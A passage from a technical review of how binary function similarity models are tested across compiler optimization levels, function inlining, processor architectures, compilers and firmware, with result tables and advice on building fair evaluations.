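| Shi and colleagues, inlining off | 10,000 | 0.569 | 0.838 | 0.946 | DEJINA, 0.958 |
| Shi and colleagues, inlining on | 10,000 | 0.503 | 0.750 | 0.883 | DEJINA, 0.891 |
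| Valenzuela and Kinder | 1,999 | 0.579 | 0.758 | not tested | CLAP with call graph, 0.867 |
| Sauger and colleagues | a few thousand | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.50 | CLAP, 0.52 |

DEJINA and HermesSim have the best scores, but their order is uncertain because Shi and colleagues used 1,000 queries per test, and a gap of about one point could be chance. *ORCAS* (2025), on another graph model, reports recall@1 12.8% higher than HermesSim's across levels, though in a pool of only 2,000.

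HermesSim scores 0.946 in one study and 0.50 in another, even though the higher score comes from the larger pool. The choice of functions probably explains part of the gap. Short functions have fewer distinguishing features, and Shi and colleagues dropped every function with fewer than five blocks, which removed about three quarters of their data. Sauger and colleagues describe no such filter. Valenzuela and Kinder made their test harder by dropping pairs whose instructions differed only in registers or addresses, which may be why CLAP did worse there than on BinaryCorp-3M, even though their pool was smaller.

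### Beyond the standard levels

All of these tests use the compiler's preset optimization levels. So do all 47 papers that Ren and colleagues surveyed, including 22 that claimed their methods withstand compiler optimization. Yet O3 turns on less than 48% of the options that GCC and LLVM offer.

To see how much variation the standard levels leave out, Ren and colleagues built BinTuner, which searches for combinations of compiler options that make a program differ as much as possible from its O0 version. The search took between 279 and 1,881 compilations per program. In all 42 cases, it found a combination further from O0 than any standard level. The BinHunt difference from O0 rose from 0.47 at O3 to 0.75 with BinTuner's options for libquantum, and from 0.49 to 0.72 for Coreutils.

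The tuned programs were also far from O3, at 0.71 and 0.72, so tuning had done more than extend the changes between O0 and O3. A model that handles O0 against O3 well might therefore still fail on them. Seven comparison tools, three of them based on machine learning, all lost accuracy. Their scores were 46–61% below the worst results reported in the papers on two of the tools.

The search targeted extreme cases, and the tools it defeated are older than HermesSim or DEJINA, so these figures don't predict how a current model would perform on ordinary software. But unusual settings do occur in practice. Ren and colleagues tracked Mirai, a family of malware that infects internet-connected devices, for a year and estimated that 42% of the variants they collected had non-standard settings. Tests that cover only O0 through O3 therefore support claims only about those levels.

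### Running the test

Five levels give ten pairs, all worth testing. If that takes too long, O0 against O3, O0 against Os, O1 against O3 and O2 against O3 cover the range from hard to easy. Testing a few builds with the release settings of real projects would show whether the results hold for other combinations of options. The pool size should stay the same throughout.

The same source functions should appear in every pair. Some functions disappear at higher optimization levels, so a change in the score may otherwise come from a change in the functions. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark for naming decompiled functions, identifies each function by its name and the file, line and column of its declaration. Identifiers taken from the debugging data changed for about 86% of functions between the two lowest levels. The benchmark's results led to different conclusions about optimization depending on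 whether the comparison used the same functions at both levels or averaged the scores at each level separately.

A filter on function size can remove one version of a function and keep the other. For example, `motion` has four blocks at O0 and five at O2, so a five-block minimum would remove only the O0 version. The tester should apply any filter to whole pairs, and report how many pairs the filter removed and how many of the remaining pairs are nearly identical.

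An evaluation should report recall@1 for each pair of optimization levels, the worst pair and the number of queries, and can add the mean. With 1,000 queries for a pair and a recall@1 near 0.5, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. Splitting the same 1,000 queries across ten pairs raises the margin to about 10 points for each pair, which is too wide to distinguish most models.

A tester can estimate the optimization level of a program that someone else compiled. The classifier in *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) separated O0 and O1 from O2 and O3 with 90.8% accuracy. When it predicted the exact level, most of its errors confused adjacent levels.

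A failed search is not always the model's fault. These checks, in order, help to find the cause:

| Check | Cause if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the start and end of both functions agree with the debugging data? | Disassembly |
| If the model reads pseudocode, is the decompiler's output valid for both? | Decompilation |
| Do both functions contain code from the same source functions? | Inlining |
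| Do both functions fit within the model's input limit? | Truncation |

If every answer is yes, the model itself is the likely cause. To confirm a disassembly failure, the tester can supply the correct boundaries and search again. Reporting the scores with both the correct boundaries and the disassembler's is useful, because users will get the second. Functions that the disassembler never finds should count as failures in that second score, since leaving them out would make the model look better when the disassembler is bad.

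A model that truncates long functions may read all of a function's optimized version but only the beginning of its O0 version, which is often longer. jTrans reads at most 512 tokens (pieces of instructions) and CLAP at most 1,024. Valenzuela and Kinder attribute the drop in both models' scores on long functions to these limits.

Before comparing optimization levels, the tester should search for functions in a repository that contains exact copies of them, as Sauger and colleagues did. A score well below 1 usually means something in the setup is broken. Asm2Vec's results show why this check is useful. The model scored 0.302 on BinaryCorp-3M and 0.18 in Sauger and colleagues' tests, but Shi and colleagues' version found only one match in 1,000 searches across levels with inlining off. The implementation or its setup may well explain such a large gap.

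## Testing for function inlining

When a compiler inlines a call, the caller contains code from two or more source functions, and the called function may no longer exist on its own. Inlining caused many of the model failures that Shi and colleagues examined. It also makes a test harder to build, because the tester has to decide what counts as a match.

### How a compiler decides

*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) traces how LLVM, the framework on which Clang is built, decides whether to inline a function call. LLVM first rules out calls that it cannot inline, such as a call whose target is unknown until the program runs. It then estimates a cost for each remaining call and inlines the call if the cost is below a threshold.

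The threshold starts at 50 for Os, 225 for O2 and 250 for O3. LLVM raises it for code it estimates will run often and lowers it for code it estimates will run rarely. The cost normally starts at zero and grows with the instructions that LLVM could not simplify away after copying them. Other things being equal, LLVM would inline a function with a cost of 240 at O3 but not at O2. If a function is private to its source file and only one call to it is left, the cost starts at −15,000, which makes inlining almost certain. LLVM can then delete the original, so the program hardly grows.

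*1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan et al., 2022) reports that GCC ranks calls by expected benefit and inlines them in that order until it reaches a limit on total inlining cost. A change elsewhere in a program can therefore determine whether GCC inlines a particular call.

### One-to-many matches

A version of the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw in a small function called `do_free_upto`, where a missing check let remote attackers crash the program. Jia, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, found that the compiler had inlined this function, copying its code into five others in a single binary. A search of that binary for the flaw should return all five, though none is named `do_free_upto`. One of them, `CMS_decrypt`, contains code from three source functions: its own, `do_free_upto` and `check_content`. If the compiler had inlined a different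 set of functions into `CMS_decrypt` in another build, the match between the two versions would be many-to-many.

Jia and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of binary functions compiled from the same source function with different compilers, optimization levels or target processors. About 70% of the pairs were one-to-one, 29% one-to-many and 1% many-to-many. These figures exclude every function that inlining removed from one of the builds.

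A simplified example shows what inlining can do to a similarity score. Suppose that the embedding of a combined function is the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The inlined function has the embedding (1, 0), and the surrounding code adds (0, 3), an unrelated vector three times as long. The combined function has the embedding (1, 3), and its cosine similarity to the original is

(1 × 1 + 0 × 3) / (1 × √10) = 0.32

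Without the surrounding code, the similarity would be 1. Any unrelated function that scores above 0.32 now outranks the right answer. The caller's own code, (0, 3), has a much higher similarity to the combined function, 9 / (3 × √10) = 0.95. A model may thus still recognize the caller but not the function inlined into it.

### How common inlining is

Jia and colleagues measured the share of binary functions that contain inlined code:

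| Programs | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GNU packages, GCC and Clang | 2.7% | 18.4% | 26.4% | 39.3% |
| 24 smaller programs, GCC | 6.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| 12 projects, including OpenSSL, GCC | 22.2% | 34.8% | 39.0% | 46.5% |

The O0 figures are above zero because programmers can mark functions to be inlined at every optimization level. The share was 57.9% in the release build of the Chromium browser and over 70% for Coreutils at O3 with link-time optimization, which lets the compiler inline across source files.

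Newer versions of Clang inline more at O1 than older ones. The versions in that study, 4 to 7, inlined little at O1 beyond what programmers had forced. *FIN* (Amouei, Fung and Charland, 2026) used Clang 13 and examined caller–callee pairs that the compiler inlined at both O2 and O3. Only 1.4% of these pairs were not inlined at O1, compared with 58% for GCC. A good score on O1 code from an old Clang is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles O1 code from a newer one.

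Compilers often remove a function after inlining it. Abusabha and colleagues found that O3 inlined 1,183 of Coreutils' 2,070 functions in at least one place and removed 997 of them completely. The other 186 existed both as separate functions and as copies inside their callers. A test that uses only functions present in every build, a common choice, would leave out nearly half of the functions in Coreutils, including the hardest to find.

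### What inlining costs in search and flaw detection

To separate the effect of inlining from that of other optimizations, Jia and colleagues took functions that remained at every optimization level and split them by whether they contained inlined code. They tested CodeCMR, a model that finds the source code for a binary function. From O0 to O3, its recall@1 fell by about 30% for functions with inlined code and only slightly for the rest. Recall@1 was nearly 80% when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code, and zero when it was longer.

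The two groups contain different functions, so some of the gap may come from the functions themselves. Shi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing builds with inlining on and off, and HermesSim lost only about six points of recall@1. But their labeling rule left out functions inlined into others.

Functions hidden by inlining matter most when searching for flaws. In Jia and colleagues' data, compilers inlined about 30% of the vulnerable functions into other functions at high optimization. At O3, VulSeeker, a model for finding known flaws, gave matches an average similarity of 94% without inlining, 81% when other code had been inlined into the vulnerable function, and 56% when the vulnerable function had been inlined into another. The study's headline figure of a 40% loss in vulnerability detection seems to refer to the drop from 94% to 56%. That drop is in similarity scores,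 so the share of flaws missed could be higher or lower.

BinXray, which checks whether a known flaw has been patched, failed more visibly. Given reference functions built without inlining, it correctly classified about two fifths of the vulnerable functions that contained inlined code. It reported that it could not analyze the rest, so an analyst can follow up on them. However, BinXray selects the functions to check by name, so it never examines a caller into which a vulnerable function has been inlined.

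### Ordinary and extreme inlining

Abusabha and colleagues tested 20 models on five tasks. They made ordinary builds and "extreme inlining" builds, which used unusual compiler settings to inline up to 80% of a package's functions.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary inlining | Extreme inlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, six models | Recall | down 6.2% | down 21.2% |
| Naming functions, AsmDepictor | Overall performance | slightly up | down 24.0% |
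| Naming functions, SymLM | Overall performance | down | down 75.7% |
| Finding 12 vulnerable functions, four models | MRR@100 | down 69% | not tested |
| Detecting malware, six models | Accuracy | not tested | 0.98 to 0.77 |
| Naming malware families, six models | Accuracy | not tested | 0.87 to 0.44 |

The similarity test counted a pair as a match if its score was above 0.5. Inlining could lower every score a little and so reduce recall at this fixed threshold, even if the true match still ranked first. The groups of pairs also differed in ways other than inlining. Asm2Vec did worse on pairs without inlining than on pairs with it because nearly half of the pairs without inlining compared O0 code with code from Oz, which shrinks programs even more than Os. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to how far a true match would drop in search rankings.

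The test on vulnerable functions had a better control because it compared the same version of OpenSSL with inlining on and off. Gemini's MRR on one router's functions fell from 0.321 to 0.004. But the test used only four queries from one router and eight from the other. On the set of four, Trex's MRR rose from 0.550 to 0.625, a smaller change than the 0.125 that would come from moving a single true match from second place to first.

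The malware results have no such control, because the published comparison doesn't include new builds with ordinary settings. The original samples were malware collected in the wild, and the altered ones were new builds of Mirai and Gafgyt, two families whose source code had leaked. Rebuilding a program can change the compiler version, the libraries and the source version as well as the inlining, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.77 is an effect of the whole rebuild, not just of the inlining.

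There are two reasons to suspect that the other changes mattered. First, the researchers had compiled the harmless programs themselves, so a classifier could partly learn to tell their builds from everyone else's. The malware they rebuilt would then look harmless regardless of inlining. Second, the most influential feature in the models was a count of instructions that the analysis tool did not recognize. Abusabha and colleagues link this feature to a memory-filling instruction that is frequent in the original malware, and whether a program contains that instruction can depend on its compiler.

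The fall in family classification is even harder to interpret, because the original test covered ten families and the rebuilt samples covered only two. A fair test would be to compile the same malware source twice with the same compiler, once with ordinary settings and once with more inlining, and compare the scores on the two builds.

### Adding callees before the comparison

One remedy is to imitate the compiler by inlining some of the callees before comparing two functions, so that an O0 function contains roughly the same code as its O3 version. BinGo, an older similarity tool, chooses these callees with hand-written rules about which functions call which. Jia and colleagues found that BinGo's inlining increased the overlap in source functions between the two versions by about 5%. When BinGo prepared O0 functions for comparison with O3, 69% of the callees it inlined should not have been,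 and it missed about 40% of those that should have been.

Asm2Vec adopts BinGo's rules but follows calls only one level deep and usually skips callees that are long relative to the caller. Compilers inline more than these rules cover. About 30% of the functions with inlined code had code inlined from deeper calls, and half of the inlined functions were longer than the function they were inlined into. Following calls to a second level would raise the share of inlined functions covered from 70% to nearly 93%.

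FIN replaces the rules with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It predicts which callees the compiler would inline at both O2 and O3, then adds their code to the caller's control-flow graph. The most useful feature was a function's distance from its callers in the binary. In GCC builds, this distance averaged about 10 kilobytes for callees that the compiler later inlined and 171 kilobytes for the others. Amouei and colleagues report that FIN raised the MRR of existing models by up to 21.54% in tests on 64-bit x86 programs.

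Some tools instead try to cut inlined code out of the caller. Amouei and colleagues argue that adding code is safer. Later optimizations can mix the two functions' instructions, so a wrong cut may delete code the caller needs, while a wrong addition only duplicates code. But added code makes functions longer, so a model with an input limit may truncate them.

### Training on inlined pairs

Adding callees does not help much when the query itself is inside another function, because the tool would have to find the right caller first. CI-Detector, from Jia and colleagues' 2024 paper, looks for traces of the query in the larger function instead. It uses three graph networks, each trained on a different kind of pair:

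- **Leaf:** another function absorbed the query, which had absorbed nothing itself.
- **Root:** the query absorbed other functions.
- **Internal:** the query absorbed other functions, and another function absorbed the result.

Each network compares control-flow graphs whose blocks list instruction names without registers or addresses. CI-Detector then takes the highest of the three similarity scores. The table gives the AUC for each kind of pair.

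| Model | Leaf | Root | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GMN | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| BinGo | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CI-Detector | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

As in the cosine example, most models do best when the query is the function that absorbed the others. CI-Detector does about equally well on all three kinds of pair, but probably owes most of its lead to being trained on such pairs, since the other learned models were used as released, without that training. A single network trained on all three kinds reached AUCs of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.85, so using three separate networks helped on two kinds and hurt on the third.

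CI-Detector reached 81% precision and 97% recall in a test where half of the pairs were true matches, which implies that it accepted about 23% of the wrong pairs. At that rate, it would accept about 2,300 functions from a pool of 10,000 wrong ones. Many false alarms involve tiny functions, such as one that only frees a piece of memory, because so much other code does the same. Both functions in each pair were compiled with the same compiler and optimization level for the same processor, so the test does not measure how well CI-Detector handles inlining combined with other changes.

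### Matching parts of functions

Another remedy is to change what the score measures. *SBridge* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) searches a binary's pseudocode for a given source function. It divides both into small units, such as conditions, loops, text strings and calls, and measures the share of the source function's units that appear in each binary function. If the source function has four units and a binary function contains all four plus twelve unrelated ones, the share is 4/4 = 1, because the unrelated units don't count. A symmetric score that divided the shared units by all the units would be 4/16 = 0.25.

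A large function can contain all the units of a small one by chance, so SBridge also weighs the functions' lengths and the calls between them. In tests on 3,904 binaries, its recall@1 was 75.13%, against 43.31% for the best competing tool. The compiler had inlined about 40% of the source functions at O2, but these scores cover inlined and other functions together. Each search also covered only one binary, built from the source code that supplied the queries, so the pool was much smaller than a firmware collection.

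Re-optimizing code fragments can make them easier to match. The tool Gitz cuts functions into fragments and runs each through a compiler's optimizer, which converts different instructions with the same effect to a standard form. Jia and colleagues describe Gitz as a way to compare code across optimization levels, but did not include it in their inlining tests. Standardizing the fragments does not show which ones came from an inlined function, so the method would still need a score that accepts partial matches.

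The published results cannot be used to rank these remedies, because each study used a different task and measure. Adding callees addresses inlining directly when the task is to match the O0 and O3 versions of a function. CI-Detector and SBridge are better suited to finding a flaw that may be inside another function, though SBridge needs the source code.

### Labeling partial matches

The debugging data that testers use to label ordinary matches can also reveal inlined code, because they link each instruction to a line in a source function. A binary function that maps to one source function has no inlined code, and one that maps to several does. The tester can then compare the query with each candidate and assign a label:

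| Label | Meaning | Counts as correct when looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Both come from the same original function and contain the same inlined functions | The same function, a flaw or reused code |
| Changed match | Both come from the same original function, but their inlined code differs | The same function, a flaw or reused code |
| Contained match | The candidate is another function that absorbed the query's original function | A flaw or reused code |

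Wrong candidates should not contain the query's original function. Otherwise, the test would penalize a model for finding `do_free_upto` inside `CMS_decrypt`. Two functions are not a match just because the compiler inlined the same small helper into both, unless that helper is the query.

The labels need some checking. Abusabha and colleagues found that debugging data can omit an inlined function if later optimizations removed all of its code. The labels can also include a function that left only an instruction or two in its caller, which gives a model almost nothing to recognize. The tester can set a minimum share of the query's code that must survive, and should report that minimum with the results. If the test is a search for a flaw, the surviving code must include the flaw.

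### Reporting the scores

Each label needs its own recall@1 and query count, because an average can hide poor results on one label. If 70% of queries have full matches with a recall@1 of 0.95, and the other 30% have partial matches with a recall@1 of 0.50, the overall recall@1 is 0.815. The average also depends on how common inlining is in the test programs, so two models' averages are comparable only on the same programs and builds.

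To measure the effect of inlining, the tester can build each program with inlining on and off, using the same compiler and optimization level, and run the same queries against both builds. If inlining leaves no separate copy of a queried function, the query should stay in the test, with the functions it was inlined into as the right answers. Turning inlining off does not affect functions that programmers have forced the compiler to inline, so Jia and colleagues took their builds without inlining and removed any function that still contained inlined code.

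## Testing on new compilers, processor architectures and firmware

Optimization and inlining rearrange a function's code but don't change the instruction set. Different types of processor use different instructions, and compilers vary in how they select and arrange them. A model may perform well on the processors and compilers in its training data but fail on others.

### What changes

Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, phones and many small devices have ARM, and many home routers have MIPS. On each pass through its loop, `motion` has to add an array element to `sum` and move on to the next element. Optimized code can do this in two instructions on both x86 and ARM:

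| 64-bit x86 | 64-bit ARM |
|---|---|
| `add eax, [rdx]` reads the element and adds it to the sum | `ldr w3, [x2], #4` reads the element and moves the pointer |
| `add rdx, 4` moves the pointer | `add w0, w0, w3` adds the element to the sum |

No instruction in one column does the same job as an instruction in the other. An x86 addition can read one of its values from memory, but ARM must first load the value into a register. The four-byte step, a useful cue for recognizing `motion`, is part of an addition on x86 and part of a load on ARM.

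The architectures also differ in their registers and in the calling convention, the agreement on where a function finds its arguments and leaves its result:

| | x86, 64-bit | ARM, 64-bit | MIPS, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction length | 1 to 15 bytes | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| General-purpose registers | 16 | 31 | 32, one fixed at zero |
| First argument | `rdi` on Linux, `rcx` on Windows | `x0` | `$a0` |
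| Result | `rax` | `x0` | `$v0` |

Word size also affects compiled code. A 32-bit processor needs at least two instructions to add two 64-bit numbers, and 32-bit x86 code usually passes arguments on the stack. *VulDec* (2026), which tested language models as decompilers, found no consistent advantage for either ARM or x86, even though ARM's fixed-length, regular instructions might seem easier for a model to learn.

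On a given processor, GCC and Clang follow the same calling convention under Linux but optimize differently, as in Godbolt's summation loop. Microsoft's compiler follows the Windows convention, in which the caller reserves 32 bytes of stack for the called function. It adds its own library routines and security checks, and it has no O3 setting, so "O3 code" has no exact counterpart on Windows. *Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance* (2025) tested two tools that split a binary into modules and found that the modules usually matched less well between compilers than between optimization levels.

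### How EXHIB separates the changes

EXHIB, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has five data sets:

| Data set | Source | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 181 open-source libraries and tools | 1,601,164 |
| Firmware | Example programs from three chip vendors | 19,794 |
| Malware | Published malware source code | 6,225 |
| Obfuscated | Standard programs after obfuscation | 139,045 |
| Independently written | Entries to 16 programming contests | 4,165 |

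The standard programs come in 32-bit and 64-bit builds for x86, ARM and MIPS, made with four versions each of GCC and Clang at five optimization levels. Fan and colleagues dropped functions with fewer than five blocks and pairs with identical content. They split the contest entries by submission and everything else by project.

Two of the nine models are fuzzy hashes. FCatalog is an unlearned byte-signature method that Marcelli and colleagues tested as Catalog1, and FunctionSimSearch also uses the control-flow graph. The other seven are Gemini, HermesSim, Asm2Vec, SAFE, Zeek, Trex and a graph network by Massarelli and colleagues. Trex came pretrained, while the other learned models were trained on each data set's own training split.

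The first column of this table lists everything that may differ within a pair of standard functions. The scores are AUCs.

| What varies | FCatalog | FunctionSimSearch | Asm2Vec | Massarelli | Gemini | SAFE | Zeek | Trex | HermesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Word size | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
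| Architecture, word size | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Compiler version | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Optimization level | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Compiler, version, level | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Compiler, version, level, word size | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
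| All five | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Gemini scores 0.96 across architectures and 0.80 across compilers, but this gap doesn't establish that a new compiler is harder than a new processor. The architecture task keeps the compiler, its version and the optimization level fixed, while the compiler task changes all three. Changing the optimization level alone lowers Gemini's score to 0.91. EXHIB has no task that changes only the compiler, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the remaining drop comes from switching between GCC and Clang.

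AUC also understates how hard the compiler task is. HermesSim's AUC on this task is 0.97, but its recall@1 is 0.72, compared with a recall@1 of 0.99 when architecture and word size vary. Its recall@1 rises to 0.91 when all five settings can vary, although that should be the hardest task. One likely reason is that randomly drawn settings sometimes match and wrong candidates for another processor are easy to reject.

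### Models that cannot read a second architecture

Asm2Vec had an AUC of 0.44 across architectures, which is worse than guessing, and a recall@1 of 0.00 when both architecture and word size varied. Its training data already included ARM and MIPS code, so more data of the same kind would probably not help. Asm2Vec learns what an instruction means from the instructions around it, and no function mixes x86 and ARM instructions, so nothing in its training links `ldr` with its x86 equivalents. *ORCAS* left Asm2Vec out of its cross-architecture test for lack of support. FCatalog fails because the same operation is encoded as different bytes on each processor.

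SAFE can learn links between architectures because it trains on matching pairs from different ones, but it loses a lot of accuracy. Its AUC across architectures is 0.79, and its recall@1 is only 0.09 when word size also varies. Gemini reaches 0.58 and HermesSim 0.99 on the same task. Some models, such as *VexIR2Vec* (VenkataKeerthy, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), avoid the problem by reading an intermediate representation.

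HermesSim's near-perfect score does not show that cross-architecture search is solved. *ORCAS* reports recall@1 9.6% higher than HermesSim's across architectures in a pool of 2,000, so HermesSim must have scored below 0.99 on that test, which also contained obfuscated functions.

Testers should report unsupported architectures separately from low scores. Retraining or a better design may raise a low score, but a model that cannot process ARM code is the wrong choice for analyzing software from an ARM-based phone or router, however well it does on x86.

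### Firmware, malware and independently written code

| Data set and what varies | FCatalog | FunctionSimSearch | Asm2Vec | Massarelli | Gemini | SAFE | Zeek | Trex | HermesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware: version | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Firmware: level | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Firmware: both | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
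| Malware: version | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Malware: level | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Malware: compiler, version, level | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Obfuscated | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Independently written | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

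The firmware set uses 15 versions of ARM's own compiler and six optimization levels. Fan and colleagues put the typical loss on firmware at 10–20%, but the loss depends heavily on the model and the task. Trex, Zeek and Asm2Vec scored 20 points lower on firmware than on standard programs when the optimization level varied, while Gemini scored 6 points lower and HermesSim 1 point lower. SAFE did slightly better on firmware than on standard programs when only the compiler version varied.

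The firmware training split has only about 11,000 functions, so part of the loss may come from too little training data. That can't explain the result for Trex, which did not train on that split.

FCatalog beat every learned model except HermesSim on all three firmware tasks, and it needed about a tenth of HermesSim's running time. Neighboring versions of one compiler probably produce many nearly identical functions, which suits a method that compares bytes. A byte hash like FCatalog may be enough for comparing releases of the same device's software, and it is also a fast baseline for testing neural models.

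These programs are vendors' examples, covering areas such as wireless protocols, sensors and motor control, and all of them run on ARM. They are a cleaner but narrower test than the router images that Shi and colleagues searched.

The malware set contains recompiled source code, not samples from infected machines. Most models do better on its compiler task than on the standard one, possibly because its compiler versions were released closer together. The high scores are therefore little evidence of how well the models would handle the malware analysts encounter.

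On independently written code, Trex had the highest recall@1 (0.34), and Gemini (0.33) and FCatalog (0.27) also beat HermesSim (0.21). Fan and colleagues examined HermesSim's five worst misses, which all involved the same function. It solved an easy problem, whether a train from station X to station Y stops at Z, by moving the train one station at a time. The other solution in the lowest-scoring pair just checked whether Z lies between X and Y. HermesSim's graph removes differences that compilers introduce, but these two programs compute the answer in different ways, so their graphs still differ.

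Trex gave most of that function's matches higher scores. Fan and colleagues attribute this to Trex's use of execution traces. Its pretraining may also have helped, since HermesSim was trained on few contest functions.

### Compilers and languages missing from training

Every compiler and architecture in EXHIB's standard test set also appears in its training set, with different projects. A model could learn the patterns that GCC and Clang each produce and score as well as one that had learned what the code does. A high score is therefore evidence of how a model handles new programs from familiar toolchains (a compiler with its linker and target processor), but not of how it would handle code from Microsoft's compiler or code for RISC-V, a newer architecture that EXHIB does not include.

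Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, ran a test with a missing compiler. They trained models of three sizes to turn pseudocode into C, using only GCC binaries and the decompiler in IDA Pro. Then they swapped GCC for Clang, or IDA Pro for Ghidra. The scores are the percentage of 164 small programming tasks for which the output passed the tests:

| Model | GCC, IDA Pro | Clang, IDA Pro | GCC, Ghidra |
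|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDecompiler, 1.3 billion parameters | 92 | 52 | 36 |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion | 94 | 65 | 51 |
| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion | 99 | 75 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4, a general language model | 72 | 53 | 54 |

The largest AutoDecompiler lost 23 points with Clang and 35 with Ghidra. Unfamiliarity explains only part of these losses, because DeepSeek-V4, which had no special training on GCC and IDA Pro, lost 19 points with Clang and 18 with Ghidra. By this comparison, the specialized training accounts for about 4 points of the Clang loss and 17 of the Ghidra loss. The comparison is rough because AutoDecompiler could revise its answers after failed tests, and DeepSeek-V4 may itself have seen more GCC code than Clang code. Still, users of models that read pseudocode should treat a change of decompiler as seriously as a change of compiler.

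A new source language comes with its own compiler, libraries and coding conventions. In *Assessing the Effects of Source Language on Binary Similarity Tools*, Doty and Kulkarni (2025) compared C and Rust programs using BSim, the similarity search built into Ghidra. On 800 binaries with more than a million functions, BSim was less accurate on Rust than on C.

BSim's design may explain this. It describes a function by small patterns of control and data flow, and gives common patterns less weight. A fixed table lists the 1,000 patterns that were most common when the developers tuned the tool. Weights in the table go as low as 0.67, and any pattern outside it gets the full weight of 1. A pattern found in nearly every Rust program but rarely in C would therefore count as distinctive, and unrelated Rust functions would look more alike than they should.

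For language models there is a comparison across four languages. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them, and gave the binaries to eight models working as agents with standard analysis tools. Each binary came with six tasks. The table shows the four strongest models' average number of tasks solved:

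| Model | C | C++ | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.22 | 5.44 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.24 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.39 | 2.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.91 |

Seven of the eight models did worse on both Rust and Go than on C. Spence and colleagues attribute this partly to training data and partly to decompilers, which print C-like text whatever the original language was. GPT-6 Astra did better on both Rust and Go than on C, so Rust and Go binaries are not inherently harder to analyze. Its averages are less certain, though, because it produced gradable results on only 181 of the 262 binaries, and the missing ones may not be spread evenly across languages. The models' training data also includes Rust and Go, so the results show the effect of less familiar languages rather than unknown ones.

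### Holding out a toolchain

To find out how a model handles an unfamiliar compiler or architecture, the tester has to remove it from training entirely:

1. Choose a whole compiler or architecture, not a version. With GCC 7 in the training data, GCC 9 is hardly new. Related compilers need care as well: Rust's standard compiler uses LLVM, as Clang does.
2. Remove its binaries from every stage that shapes the model, including pretraining, the vocabulary, the choice of similarity threshold and any table of weights like BSim's. If the pretraining data are unknown, the result should say so.
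3. Keep the split by project, so that the test functions are new as well.
4. Train a second copy that does include the toolchain, with the same total number of functions.
5. Run both copies on the same source functions, with wrong candidates from the same toolchain as the true match. Keep the optimization level, disassembler and decompiler fixed.
6. Repeat with each of the other toolchains held out in turn, and report the worst result next to the average.

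Comparing the model with a second copy that was also trained on the new compiler's code shows how much of a loss comes from unfamiliarity. Suppose recall@1 is 0.90 on GCC code, while on Clang code it is 0.70 for the copy that never saw Clang and 0.82 for the copy that did. Of the 20-point drop, 12 points come from not having seen Clang code. The other 8 remain even after training on it, so that code is harder for the model.

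Function search is worth testing both across toolchains and within the new one. In the cross-toolchain test, the queries come from the new toolchain and the repository from a familiar one, as when an analyst looks for known library code in an unfamiliar device. Drawing both from the new toolchain shows whether the model can tell that toolchain's functions apart at all.

RISC-V is a convenient choice for a held-out architecture because GCC and Clang can both compile for it. But its instructions resemble those of MIPS more than those of x86, so a model trained on MIPS has an advantage. Holding out x86 as well would be a stricter test.

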